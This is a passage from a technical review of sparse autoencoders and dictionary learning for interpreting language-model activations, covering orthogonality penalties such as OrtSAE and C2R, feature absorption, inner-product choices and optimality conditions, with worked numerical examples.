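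The constraint is useful for concepts that exclude each other, such as the languages a passage might be written in, but wrong for a photograph of a dog on a bus, because both concepts are present. Requiring disjoint atoms makes sense when each column of A should belong to one part, as a pixel might belong to one part of a face. This requirement suits neural networks less well, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

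If both factors are orthogonal, each group of inputs can use only its own group of neurons. *Notes on Low-rank Matrix Factorization* calls this too restrictive and recommends adding a third factor, S, to give A ≈ ZSD when clustering inputs and neurons at the same time. S allows one group of inputs to use several groups of neurons. Photographs of animals and photographs of vehicles could then share neurons that respond to outdoor scenes.

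### More atoms than dimensions

An overcomplete dictionary cannot be orthogonal, but its atoms can come close. Its coherence is the largest overlap between any two atoms, scaled to length 1:

μ = max |dᵢ·dⱼ| over all pairs with i ≠ j

The Welch bound limits how small this can be. Shi and colleagues give a short proof, written here for k atoms in n dimensions, with k > n. Let G = DDᵀ be the matrix of all the cosines.

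1. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to k.
2. At most n eigenvalues are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those n are equal, so it is at least k²/n.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting k for the diagonal leaves at least k(k − n)/n for the k(k − 1) other entries.

The root-mean-square cosine between different atoms is therefore at least

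√( (k − n) / (n(k − 1)) )

and the coherence cannot be lower than this. For three atoms in a plane the bound is 0.5, which atoms 120° apart attain.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 atoms for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. At most 2,304 of the atoms can be mutually orthogonal. However, the lower bound on the root-mean-square cosine similarity between atoms is only 0.0205, so a typical pair can be within about 1.2° of a right angle.

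Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, their cosines have a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains, so in 2,304 dimensions the root-mean-square cosine is 0.0208. A low average cosine is therefore no evidence that training has separated the concepts. There is more room to improve on the largest cosine, which would be about 0.13 among 65,536 random atoms.

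Small overlaps can also add up. By the third step of the proof, the squared cosines between one atom and all the others sum to at least (k − n)/n on average, which is 27 for this dictionary. Adding one unit of an atom to an activation typically changes the activation's dot product with each other atom by only 0.02, but the total squared change across those atoms is about 27 times the squared change for the intended atom. A threshold, as in a sparse autoencoder, can remove most of these small changes.

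Miller and colleagues base near-orthogonality on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism should not affect the others. For a simplified model that reads concepts with dot products and no threshold, they proved an upper limit on the unwanted effect of changing one atom. This limit rises with the mean squared cosine, so reducing overlap lowers it. But even the best arrangement leaves the total of 27, so the theorem does not guarantee isolated changes in a dictionary this large.

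Low coherence can also guarantee that a sparse code is unique. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, use a standard result from compressed sensing. If

μ < 1/(2m − 1)

no activation has two different codes with at most m active atoms each. For the dictionary above, the Welch bound limits this guarantee to 24 active atoms at best. With random atoms and a coherence of 0.13, it covers only four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Shi and colleagues point out that stronger properties of a dictionary can guarantee recovery with many more active atoms.

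Spreading the atoms as widely as possible does not always make concepts recoverable. The three atoms 120° apart add up to zero, so an input with equal amounts of all three concepts has the same activation as an input with none.

A network may also benefit from placing related concepts close together. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that often occur together share similar directions and help to reconstruct each other. Near-orthogonality would also be wrong for the weekday circle, where adjacent days are 51° apart and have a cosine of 0.62.

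### Angles depend on the inner product

All these angles use the ordinary dot product. A more general inner product has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uSvᵀ

where S is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. In the 60° example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.58) and (−0.58, 1.67) gives c₁ and c₂ length 1 and makes them orthogonal. Such a matrix exists for any set of linearly independent directions. Calling concepts orthogonal therefore says little unless there is an independent reason for the choice of S.

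A network's outputs do not always determine the angles between its activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in a language model's output layer, which takes the dot product of the final activation a with a vector γ for each word. Replacing a with aM and γ with γM⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every dot product and every word probability unchanged, but it can change the angle between two activations.

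Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out a similar freedom in attention layers, which compare query vectors with key vectors through dot products. If we double the second coordinate of every key and halve that of every query, the layer computes the same thing, but the cosine between the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) changes from 0 to −0.6. Yao and colleagues conclude that an angle between keys describes one set of weights rather than the function the model computes. To claim anything more general, researchers would have to show that the angle is stable across training runs.

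### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. For example, a word's language can change without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman. In practice, researchers estimate the inner product's matrix S as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors γ, which amounts to whitening those vectors and then using the dot product.

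The definition makes separable concepts orthogonal, so evidence that they are orthogonal has to come from the estimate, which uses no concept labels. Estimated values near zero for separable pairs and clearly larger ones for related pairs would support the principle.

Park and colleagues later extended the idea to hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and tested it on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. The vector for a general concept should be orthogonal to the difference between it and the vector for a more specific concept, but not to the specific concept's vector. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1), their difference (0, 1) is orthogonal to "animal", but the cosine between "dog" and "animal" is 0.89.

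This is a much weaker assumption than mutual orthogonality. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses it to build a dictionary, and also requires the children of each concept to be equally far apart. It proves that a tree of depth L with b children per concept needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. With a depth of 4 and five children per concept, this minimum is only 8, although the tree contains more than a hundred concepts.

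The condition can also hold regardless of what the concepts mean. If a general concept's vector is the average of two specific concepts' vectors, and those two have equal length, the average is orthogonal to its difference from each of them. In the 60° example, the average that PCA finds would then represent the general concept, so the same components that fail for two unrelated concepts could suit two kinds of animal.

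Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they should not. The random cosines above support part of this objection, because near-zero values are expected without any conceptual structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found hierarchical structure in Gemma's word vectors with and without whitening, and argues instead that patterns of word co-occurrence can produce the approximate orthogonality. On this account, the geometry does reflect relations between words, but the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies.

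Whichever explanation is right, the choice of inner product affects which atoms a factorisation finds, because the squared reconstruction error also depends on it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that dictionary learning on a model's word vectors did not yield meaningful features without whitening.

### The atomic inner product

The causal inner product applies to the output layer's word vectors. Hu and colleagues proposed an atomic inner product for activations throughout the model, with

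S = (DᵀD)⁻¹

If there are as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions, this makes them exactly orthonormal. The matrix in the 60° example is the atomic inner product for c₁ and c₂. With more atoms than dimensions, no inner product can make them all orthogonal, and Hu and colleagues ask only for small overlaps. But the atoms' average squared length under S is then n/k, or 0.25 for four times as many atoms as dimensions. Their inner products are therefore smaller than their cosines, so one has to divide the inner products by the atoms' lengths before comparing them with the coherence limit above.

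Since D is unknown, Hu and colleagues estimate S as the inverse of the average of aᵀa over many activations. If a = zD, that average is

E[aᵀa] = Dᵀ E[zᵀz] D

This matches DᵀD, apart from scale, if E[zᵀz] is a multiple of the identity, which means that the concepts have orthogonal codes and equal average squared strength. The estimate works in the 60° example because the concepts are equally common and never occur together. But suppose two concepts have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third of the inputs contain only the first, a third only the second and a third both. The estimated inner product then puts them 120° apart. The distortion is smaller for rare concepts. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, the angle is about 93°.

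Hu and colleagues tested their atomic inner product by measuring the angles between activations for 128 named entities in several families of language models. The angles centred well away from 90° under the dot product, because the activations share a dominant direction. They centred near 90° under the atomic inner product, which the team estimated from 100,000 other activations per layer.

This is weak evidence that the new angles reflect how the models represent concepts, because whitening produces much of the effect by construction. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that whitening a sample with its own mean and covariance gives it a mean of exactly zero and an identity covariance matrix. Hu and colleagues do not subtract the mean, but the result is similar. For two independent activations from the distribution used for the estimate, the average inner product is below 1, while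 the average squared length is n. Unless the lengths vary greatly, the angles will centre near 90° whatever the activations represent.

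## Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, but a penalty during training can push them apart. Researchers add one mainly because sparse autoencoders often learn atoms that mix several concepts. A mixed atom overlaps with the atoms for the concepts it contains, so a penalty on overlap should discourage mixing. Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of mixing, feature absorption and feature composition.

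### Absorption and composition

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of absorption in a public autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One atom seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed inactive on "short", where an atom for that word was active instead. The "short" atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main atom's. But its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

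Removing the "short" atom greatly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the S direction out of the atom and repeated the test. The model was therefore still using the letter information, but the autoencoder had assigned it to the "short" atom instead of the atom for S.

A small example shows why sparsity encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" adds (0, 1). Other S words then have the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1).

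| Atoms | Code for other S words | Code for "short" | Sum of coefficients for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but absorption leaves "short" with one active atom instead of two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, proved that an ℓ1 penalty also rewards partial absorption. If the general concept has strength s, the specific one has strength t, and the specific atom takes over a share α of the general concept, the coefficients add up to

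(1 − α)s + √(α²s² + t²)

This sum falls steadily as α rises from 0 to 1. A limit on the number of active atoms rewards only complete absorption, because the general atom stays active until α reaches 1.

In feature composition, the concepts are independent. If a dictionary has one atom for "red" and one for "square", representing a red square takes two active atoms. Adding a third atom for "red square" reduces this to one. The original two are still needed for red circles and blue squares, so composition takes up an extra atom, and larger dictionaries have more room for it. Absorption needs no extra atom, because the word "short" always starts with S.

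Absorption can occur even when the true directions are exactly orthogonal. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-atom autoencoder on artificial data with four orthogonal features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, its atom absorbed the other's direction. In this case an orthogonality penalty would push the dictionary back towards the true directions. Changing the number of atoms or the sparsity does not seem to be enough to prevent absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found it in every one of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested.

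### The OrtSAE penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added an orthogonality penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder. At each training step, their method divides the atoms at random into chunks of equal size. For each atom, it finds the largest cosine with any other atom in the same chunk, then squares these values and averages them over all k atoms:

(1/k) Σᵢ ( max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )², where j ≠ i and both are in the same chunk

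In the table above, the penalty is 0 for the first dictionary and 0.5 for the second. It uses the largest cosine rather than the largest absolute cosine, so it does not penalise opposed atoms such as h and −h. A non-negative code needs these pairs to represent concepts with two poles.

The chunks keep the amount of computation manageable. A dictionary of 65,536 atoms has about 2.1 billion pairs, and doubling its size would quadruple that number. Chunks of 8,192 atoms reduce the number to 268 million, and doubling the dictionary then only doubles it. Any two atoms share a chunk in about one step out of eight, so the penalty still reaches most overlapping pairs over a long training run. Korznikov and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight. The results were similar, and training took 11% longer than without the penalty. Using 64 chunks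 instead of 8 cut the extra time to 4% but left more overlap between atoms.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 atoms. Korznikov and colleagues report that, with an average of 70 active atoms per token, their autoencoders showed 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than traditional autoencoders, and were 6% better at removing spurious correlations. They also trained autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, and the table gives those results in that order. The table's other baseline, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smaller dictionaries learn broad concepts and the larger ones add specific concepts.

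| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.843 / 0.769 | 0.811 / 0.722 | 0.836 / 0.762 |
| Mean cosine with the nearest atom | 0.354 / 0.327 | 0.148 / 0.149 | 0.112 / 0.107 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 / 0.461 | 0.349 / 0.323 | 0.340 / 0.316 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 / 0.148 | 0.015 / 0.022 | 0.095 / 0.070 |
| Spurious correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.308 / 0.103 | 0.385 / 0.191 | 0.322 / 0.151 |

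The penalty reduced explained variance by only 0.7 percentage points in both models and cut absorption by more than half. Automated interpretability at layer 12 was about the same for all three methods. Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than OrtSAE and did better at removing spurious correlations, but they explained 3 to 5 points less variance than BatchTopK.

The composition score is weaker evidence than the absorption and spurious correlation tests, which depend on how the atoms respond to text and are therefore more independent of the penalty. To calculate the score, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms and measured how well it could rebuild each one from about four shared parts. Random directions would also be hard to rebuild this way, so pushing atoms apart should lower the score whether or not they correspond to concepts.

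The "9% more distinct features" figure means that 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's atoms were that dissimilar to every OrtSAE atom. This does not show that the new atoms represent new concepts, because an atom that is never active could also count as distinct. Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of the atoms in their own OrtSAE run were never active, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

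Individual examples suggest that OrtSAE separated some mixed atoms. A BatchTopK atom for the token "jaw" was close to a weighted sum of three OrtSAE atoms, one for "jaw", one for mouths and one for the letters "aw". Korznikov and colleagues chose their examples from atoms that such sums reproduced well, so the examples do not show how common such separation is.

A penalty on cosines may be unable to eliminate absorption. The "short" atom needed a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, because a large coefficient made up for the small overlap. The average cosine between an OrtSAE atom and its nearest neighbour is about the same. The penalty is also equally strong for rare and common atoms, whereas the sparsity gained from absorption grows with the number of inputs on which it happens.

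### Side effects of interventions

To derive their limit on the side effects of changing one atom, Miller and colleagues compared the output that the true concepts should produce with the output of a model that reads each concept by a dot product. Let W be the matrix that turns concepts into outputs, ‖W‖ the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and G = DDᵀ the matrix of cosines. Let q be the mean squared cosine between different atoms. If one adds δ to a single coefficient, the expected squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over the choice of atom, is at most

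½‖W‖² ( E‖z(G − I)‖² + δ²(k − 1)q )

The first term in the brackets is the interference before the intervention, and the second is the interference the intervention adds. Both are zero when the atoms are orthogonal.

For their dictionary of 65,536 atoms, (k − 1)q is at least the 27 calculated earlier. With δ and ‖W‖ both equal to 1, the second term then allows a squared difference of about 13.7. But two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the limit rules out no possible difference.

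Miller and colleagues also retrained an existing TopK autoencoder of this size for Gemma-2-2B on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between atoms. At each step, this penalty covers every pair in a random sample of 1,024 atoms, whereas OrtSAE penalises only each atom's largest overlap. They compared penalty strengths of λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the language model around it. All the information from the earlier layers had to pass through 20 active atoms per token. Even so, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the four penalty strengths. It was just below the 66.5 to 77.7% reported for 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data.

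To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 atoms that each respond to a man's first name and inserted each name into 30 GSM8K problems. Whenever the atom for that name was active, they switched it off and activated the atom for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the orthogonality penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

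Miller and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged accuracy is a weak test of side effects, because a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. They also measured how much of the original answer's wording remained after the swap, and how much the set of active atoms changed.

| Penalty strength λ | Share of original wording kept (higher is better) | Change in active atoms (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
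| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty was slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the two weaker penalties were worse than none, even though they reduced the overlap between atoms. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, each increase in the penalty should have reduced them. The evidence that near-orthogonal atoms make swaps succeed more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce side effects.

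The fine-tuning also limits what the experiment shows about Gemma's own concepts, because the model could adapt to each dictionary, including the most orthogonal one. The result shows that a model can be fine-tuned to use near-orthogonal atoms with little loss in performance, but not whether the original model already represented its concepts that way. This limitation matters to someone who wants to explain an existing model, but may not matter to someone who wants a model that is easier to control.

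### Concepts that overlap

The main objection to orthogonality penalties is that real concepts are often correlated or nested. The penalty does harm when the concepts' directions overlap. Correlation alone is not a problem, because concepts that occur together can still have orthogonal directions, as in the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues. The two concepts in the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), are 60° apart, so their directions overlap. If a strong penalty moves the atoms to (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input that contains only the second concept has the code (0.5, 0.87). The atom for the first concept is then active when it should be inactive, which is the opposite error to absorption.

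When concepts are nested, the right dictionary depends on what an atom is supposed to represent. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1), as in the earlier example, orthogonal atoms would represent "animal" and whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A dictionary with a single atom for "dog" fits equally well, because every dog is an animal and so the two parts never need to be separated. We therefore cannot tell from reconstruction which version the network uses.

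Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary sparse autoencoders favour near-orthogonal atoms even without an orthogonality penalty. These autoencoders compute all the coefficients in one pass, which reliably identifies the active atoms only if the atoms overlap little.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the activation is (4, 1), which is four times the first atom plus the third. The activation's dot products with the atoms are 4, 3.8 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest would choose the first two atoms and miss the third. The second atom scores highly only because it overlaps with the first. Trained encoder weights can correct some of these errors, but a dictionary whose atoms overlap less avoids them.

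The remedy that Costa and colleagues propose is MP-SAE, an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, a much older algorithm that selects one atom at a time:

1. Start with the activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Select the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, and use that dot product as its coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual and return to step 2, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

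In the example, the algorithm first selects (1, 0) with a coefficient of 4. This leaves the residual (0, 1), whose dot products with the atoms are 0, 0.6 and 1, so it next selects (0, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. Each step leaves a residual orthogonal to the atom just selected and at most as long as the previous residual. But the first choice can be wrong. For the activation (2, 1), the algorithm first selects (0.8, 0.6), and after two steps it has not found the exact solution, 2(1, 0) + (0, 1).

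Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass autoencoders on MNIST images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level. With ten active atoms, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Across the whole dictionary, its atoms overlapped more than those of the other autoencoders, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Early steps tended to select atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

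These results support the claim that one-pass encoders have difficulty with overlapping atoms. They are weaker evidence that such encoders miss real concepts, because nobody knows the true concepts in MNIST and the main experiments used pixels instead of a network's activations.

The finding seems to conflict with OrtSAE, which starts from the view that one-pass autoencoders have too much overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine between a BatchTopK atom and its nearest neighbour was 0.354, far from orthogonal. The two could be reconciled if overlap causes difficulties only when both atoms have to be active on the same input. In absorption, the specific atom replaces the general one, so their overlap does not interfere with encoding. On this view, a penalty should target only the overlap between atoms that are used together.

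### Penalising fewer overlaps

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* relaxes the constraint by applying the orthogonality penalty only to top-level atoms, which represent general concepts. Each top-level atom has its own small autoencoder for more specific concepts, and these specific atoms are free to overlap with their parent. A specific atom can be active only when its parent is, so a "dog" atom could not replace an "animal" atom above it.

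A weaker penalty encourages bi-orthogonality. Let wᵢ be the encoder weights that compute the coefficient of atom i. The penalty pushes wᵢ·dⱼ towards zero for i ≠ j, so that adding atom j to an activation does not change the coefficient of atom i. The atoms themselves need not be orthogonal. For the concepts (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the encoder weights (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15) satisfy the condition exactly, although the atoms are 60° apart. With more atoms than dimensions, the condition can hold only approximately.

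On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder and had less absorption. The atoms it used for the same sentence in different languages were also more similar. The bi-orthogonality penalty probably contributed little to these results. When the researchers removed it in a smaller experiment on word vectors, they saw no obvious loss of interpretability or hierarchy, although they judged this by inspecting examples. They kept the penalty mainly because it reduced the number of atoms that were never active. They did not compare their method with OrtSAE.

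Jin and colleagues kept OrtSAE's focus on nearest neighbours but made the penalty depend on activity. Their method, C²R, finds the nearest neighbour j of each atom i and averages

max(cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), 0)² · (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

over all atoms. Here zᵢ is the column of coefficients for atom i across a batch of inputs. The squared cosine limits the penalty to similar atoms, and the column lengths make it stronger for atoms that are active often or strongly. Jin and colleagues describe it as a penalty on similar atoms that are active together, but the formula adds the two lengths, so it gives the same value whether the atoms are active on the same inputs or on different ones.

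The column lengths can reverse the preference for absorption. Suppose 25 of 100 inputs contain a general concept, 5 of those 25 also contain a specific one, and each concept has strength 1 when present.

| Share of the general concept absorbed | Sum of coefficients | Sum of column lengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 7.24 |
| One third | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| All | 27.1 | 7.63 |

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty is lowest with complete absorption, whereas the sum of column lengths is lower with none than with all. However, it is lowest when the specific atom absorbs a third of the general concept. In general, the column lengths favour reducing absorption only while the share α is above

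1 / (√(S/T) + 1)

where S is the sum of squared strengths of the general concept on inputs without the specific one, and T is the corresponding sum for the specific concept. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of atoms that showed absorption and found that 88.1% were above this threshold. The median ratio S/T in their data was about 82, which gives a threshold of 10%. The guarantee is therefore that the lengths push absorption down to a low level, not that they remove it.

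The table compares C²R with OrtSAE and the earlier methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 atoms and 100 active per token. The absorption scores and cosines are averages over five training runs.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Mean cosine with the nearest atom | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
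| Spurious correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Atoms that are never active | 0.06% | 0.10% | 4.61% | 0.90% |

C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE on average (0.066 ± 0.019 against 0.082 ± 0.020), but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The difference was larger on Llama-3-8B, where C²R scored 0.041 and OrtSAE scored 0.098. C²R also left far fewer atoms unused, which fits its weaker pressure on rarely active atoms. Adding C²R to an OrtSAE lowered absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052.

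Without the cosine factor, which restricts the penalty to similar atoms, the penalty badly damaged reconstruction. But both an absorbing atom and a separate concept whose direction naturally overlaps with another's can have high cosine similarity, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress such separate concepts.

Both studies also contain evidence that other methods can reduce absorption without an orthogonality penalty, and sometimes by more. Matryoshka autoencoders have no such penalty, and their atoms overlapped more than OrtSAE's in every comparison, yet they had less absorption than OrtSAE each time and less than C²R in most cases. Jin and colleagues favour C²R because Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations less accurately, but the difference was small on their measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions (0.960 against 0.963 in the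 main comparison).

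## Whether a constraint reveals concepts or imposes them

Every factorisation method returns factors that satisfy its own constraints, whatever the data look like. PCA finds orthogonal directions in pure noise, and k-means divides an evenly spread cloud of points into clusters. Orthogonal atoms from PCA are therefore no evidence that a network's concepts are orthogonal, and the same goes for non-negative codes and blocks. Evidence has to come from a property the constraint did not guarantee, or from a test the factorisation could have failed. Hoyer, for example, found oriented edges with a constraint that does not involve orientation.

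### Concepts that an encoder can isolate

Some of the constraints in a sparse autoencoder are implicit in its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses which activations can switch an atom on. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom is active when a weighted sum of the neurons exceeds a threshold, so the activations that switch it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The atom can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

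Suppose three equally common concepts have activations near 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. Any boundary that puts 2 on the active side also puts 1 or 3 there, so an atom for the middle concept has an F1 score of at most 0.67. The code as a whole can still identify the middle concept. If one atom is active above 1.5 and another above 2.5, the middle concept is present when only the first is active. But someone who interprets atoms one at a time will miss it, because no single atom represents it.

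The atoms in a TopK autoencoder compete, which Hindupur and colleagues say suits concepts that differ in direction. TopK also gives every input the same number of active atoms, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had atoms with a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no atom scored above 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. Another data set had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active atoms exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no single number of active atoms suited all five.

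They then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose encoder assumes that concepts are separated by distance. Each atom has a prototype wⱼ, a point in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(v), with vⱼ = −λ‖a − wⱼ‖²

Sparsemax returns the vector nearest to v whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the activation 2 gives v = (−1, 0, −1) and the code (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept now has its own atom. SpaDE had atoms with perfect scores for both kinds of cluster, and the best single-atom scores for ten classes of photographs in the image model DINOv2.

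These tests favour SpaDE because, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, the concepts in them exclude each other. SpaDE's coefficients add up to 1, so its reconstructions are weighted averages of atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that codes of this kind can only reach points between the atoms, whereas ordinary non-negative codes can reach a whole cone. Like the mixture of factor analysers discussed earlier, SpaDE would therefore struggle with an input that contains two concepts at once. The experiments show that the encoder affects which concepts get their own atom, but they don't show which encoder suits a real network.

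### What sparsity imposes by itself

A perfect encoder would not remove the problem, because the sparsity objective also favours certain atoms. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the standard objective, with squared error, an ℓ1 penalty, non-negative codes, atoms of length 1 and a bias. At any optimum, every pair of atoms i and j must satisfy

1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≤ (largest zⱼ on inputs where atom i is inactive) / (mean zⱼ over all inputs)

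To see why, we can subtract εzⱼ from zᵢ on every input and add εdᵢ to dⱼ, for some small ε. The reconstruction stays the same. Once we rescale dⱼ to length 1, the mean sum of coefficients is lower by ε(1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)) times the mean of zⱼ. But wherever atom i was inactive and atom j was active, the coefficient of atom i is now negative. To prevent this, we have to raise zᵢ on every input by ε times the largest zⱼ on those inputs, and let the bias cancel the effect on the reconstruction. At an optimum, this increase in the mean sum must be at least as large as the earlier decrease, which gives the inequality.

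Absorption follows. Suppose 20 of 100 tokens start with S, and 5 of those are "short". If a dictionary has separate, orthogonal atoms for the letter and the word, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, because the atom for "short" is never active without the atom for S. So this dictionary cannot be optimal, even if it matches the network's own features exactly. With absorption, the "short" atom is (0.71, 0.71) and the S atom is inactive on "short". The left side falls to 0.29 and the right side rises to 20. Absorption in an autoencoder is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for the first letter.

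The same objective can split one quantity into two atoms that point in opposite directions. Suppose the activations vary along a single line and take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, as a measure of text length might. The coefficients for each value add up to its distance from the bias. The total distance is smallest, at 6, when the bias is the median, 2, but values above and below the bias then need separate atoms. A bias of 0 would need only one atom, but the total would be 10. Dorrell proved that one-dimensional data never need more than two atoms, and that when the penalty is small, one is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time.

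This fits a finding that Dorrell set out to explain. In autoencoders for Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs of atoms that were active on 10 to 50% of tokens, and the pairs disappeared when the code could take negative values. Text length has no opposite, so a pair of opposed atoms does not show that a concept has two poles.

An ℓ1 penalty also encourages splitting (see the section on group sparsity). Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can even give each direction in the data, measured from the bias, its own atom.

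Dorrell used the inequality as a diagnostic. In a public autoencoder trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, none of about 14 million pairs of atoms violated it. Dorrell then applied the same autoencoder to activations from other layers.

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that violate the condition | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unexplained share of variance | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

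A violation shows that the dictionary is not optimal for the data. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a pair can pass on the strength of a single token where atom j is active without atom i. At layer 10 the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess, yet only three pairs failed. Reconstruction error is therefore a more sensitive sign of a poor fit, but violations can show which atoms have changed their meaning. In Python code, an atom that responds to islands and beaches in web text was active only where an atom for stray spaces was also active, so its old label would wrongly suggest that indented code mentions islands.

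Passing is also weak evidence that the atoms match the network's concepts. In the example with "short", the dictionary with absorption passes and the one with the true features fails.

### Agreement between dictionaries

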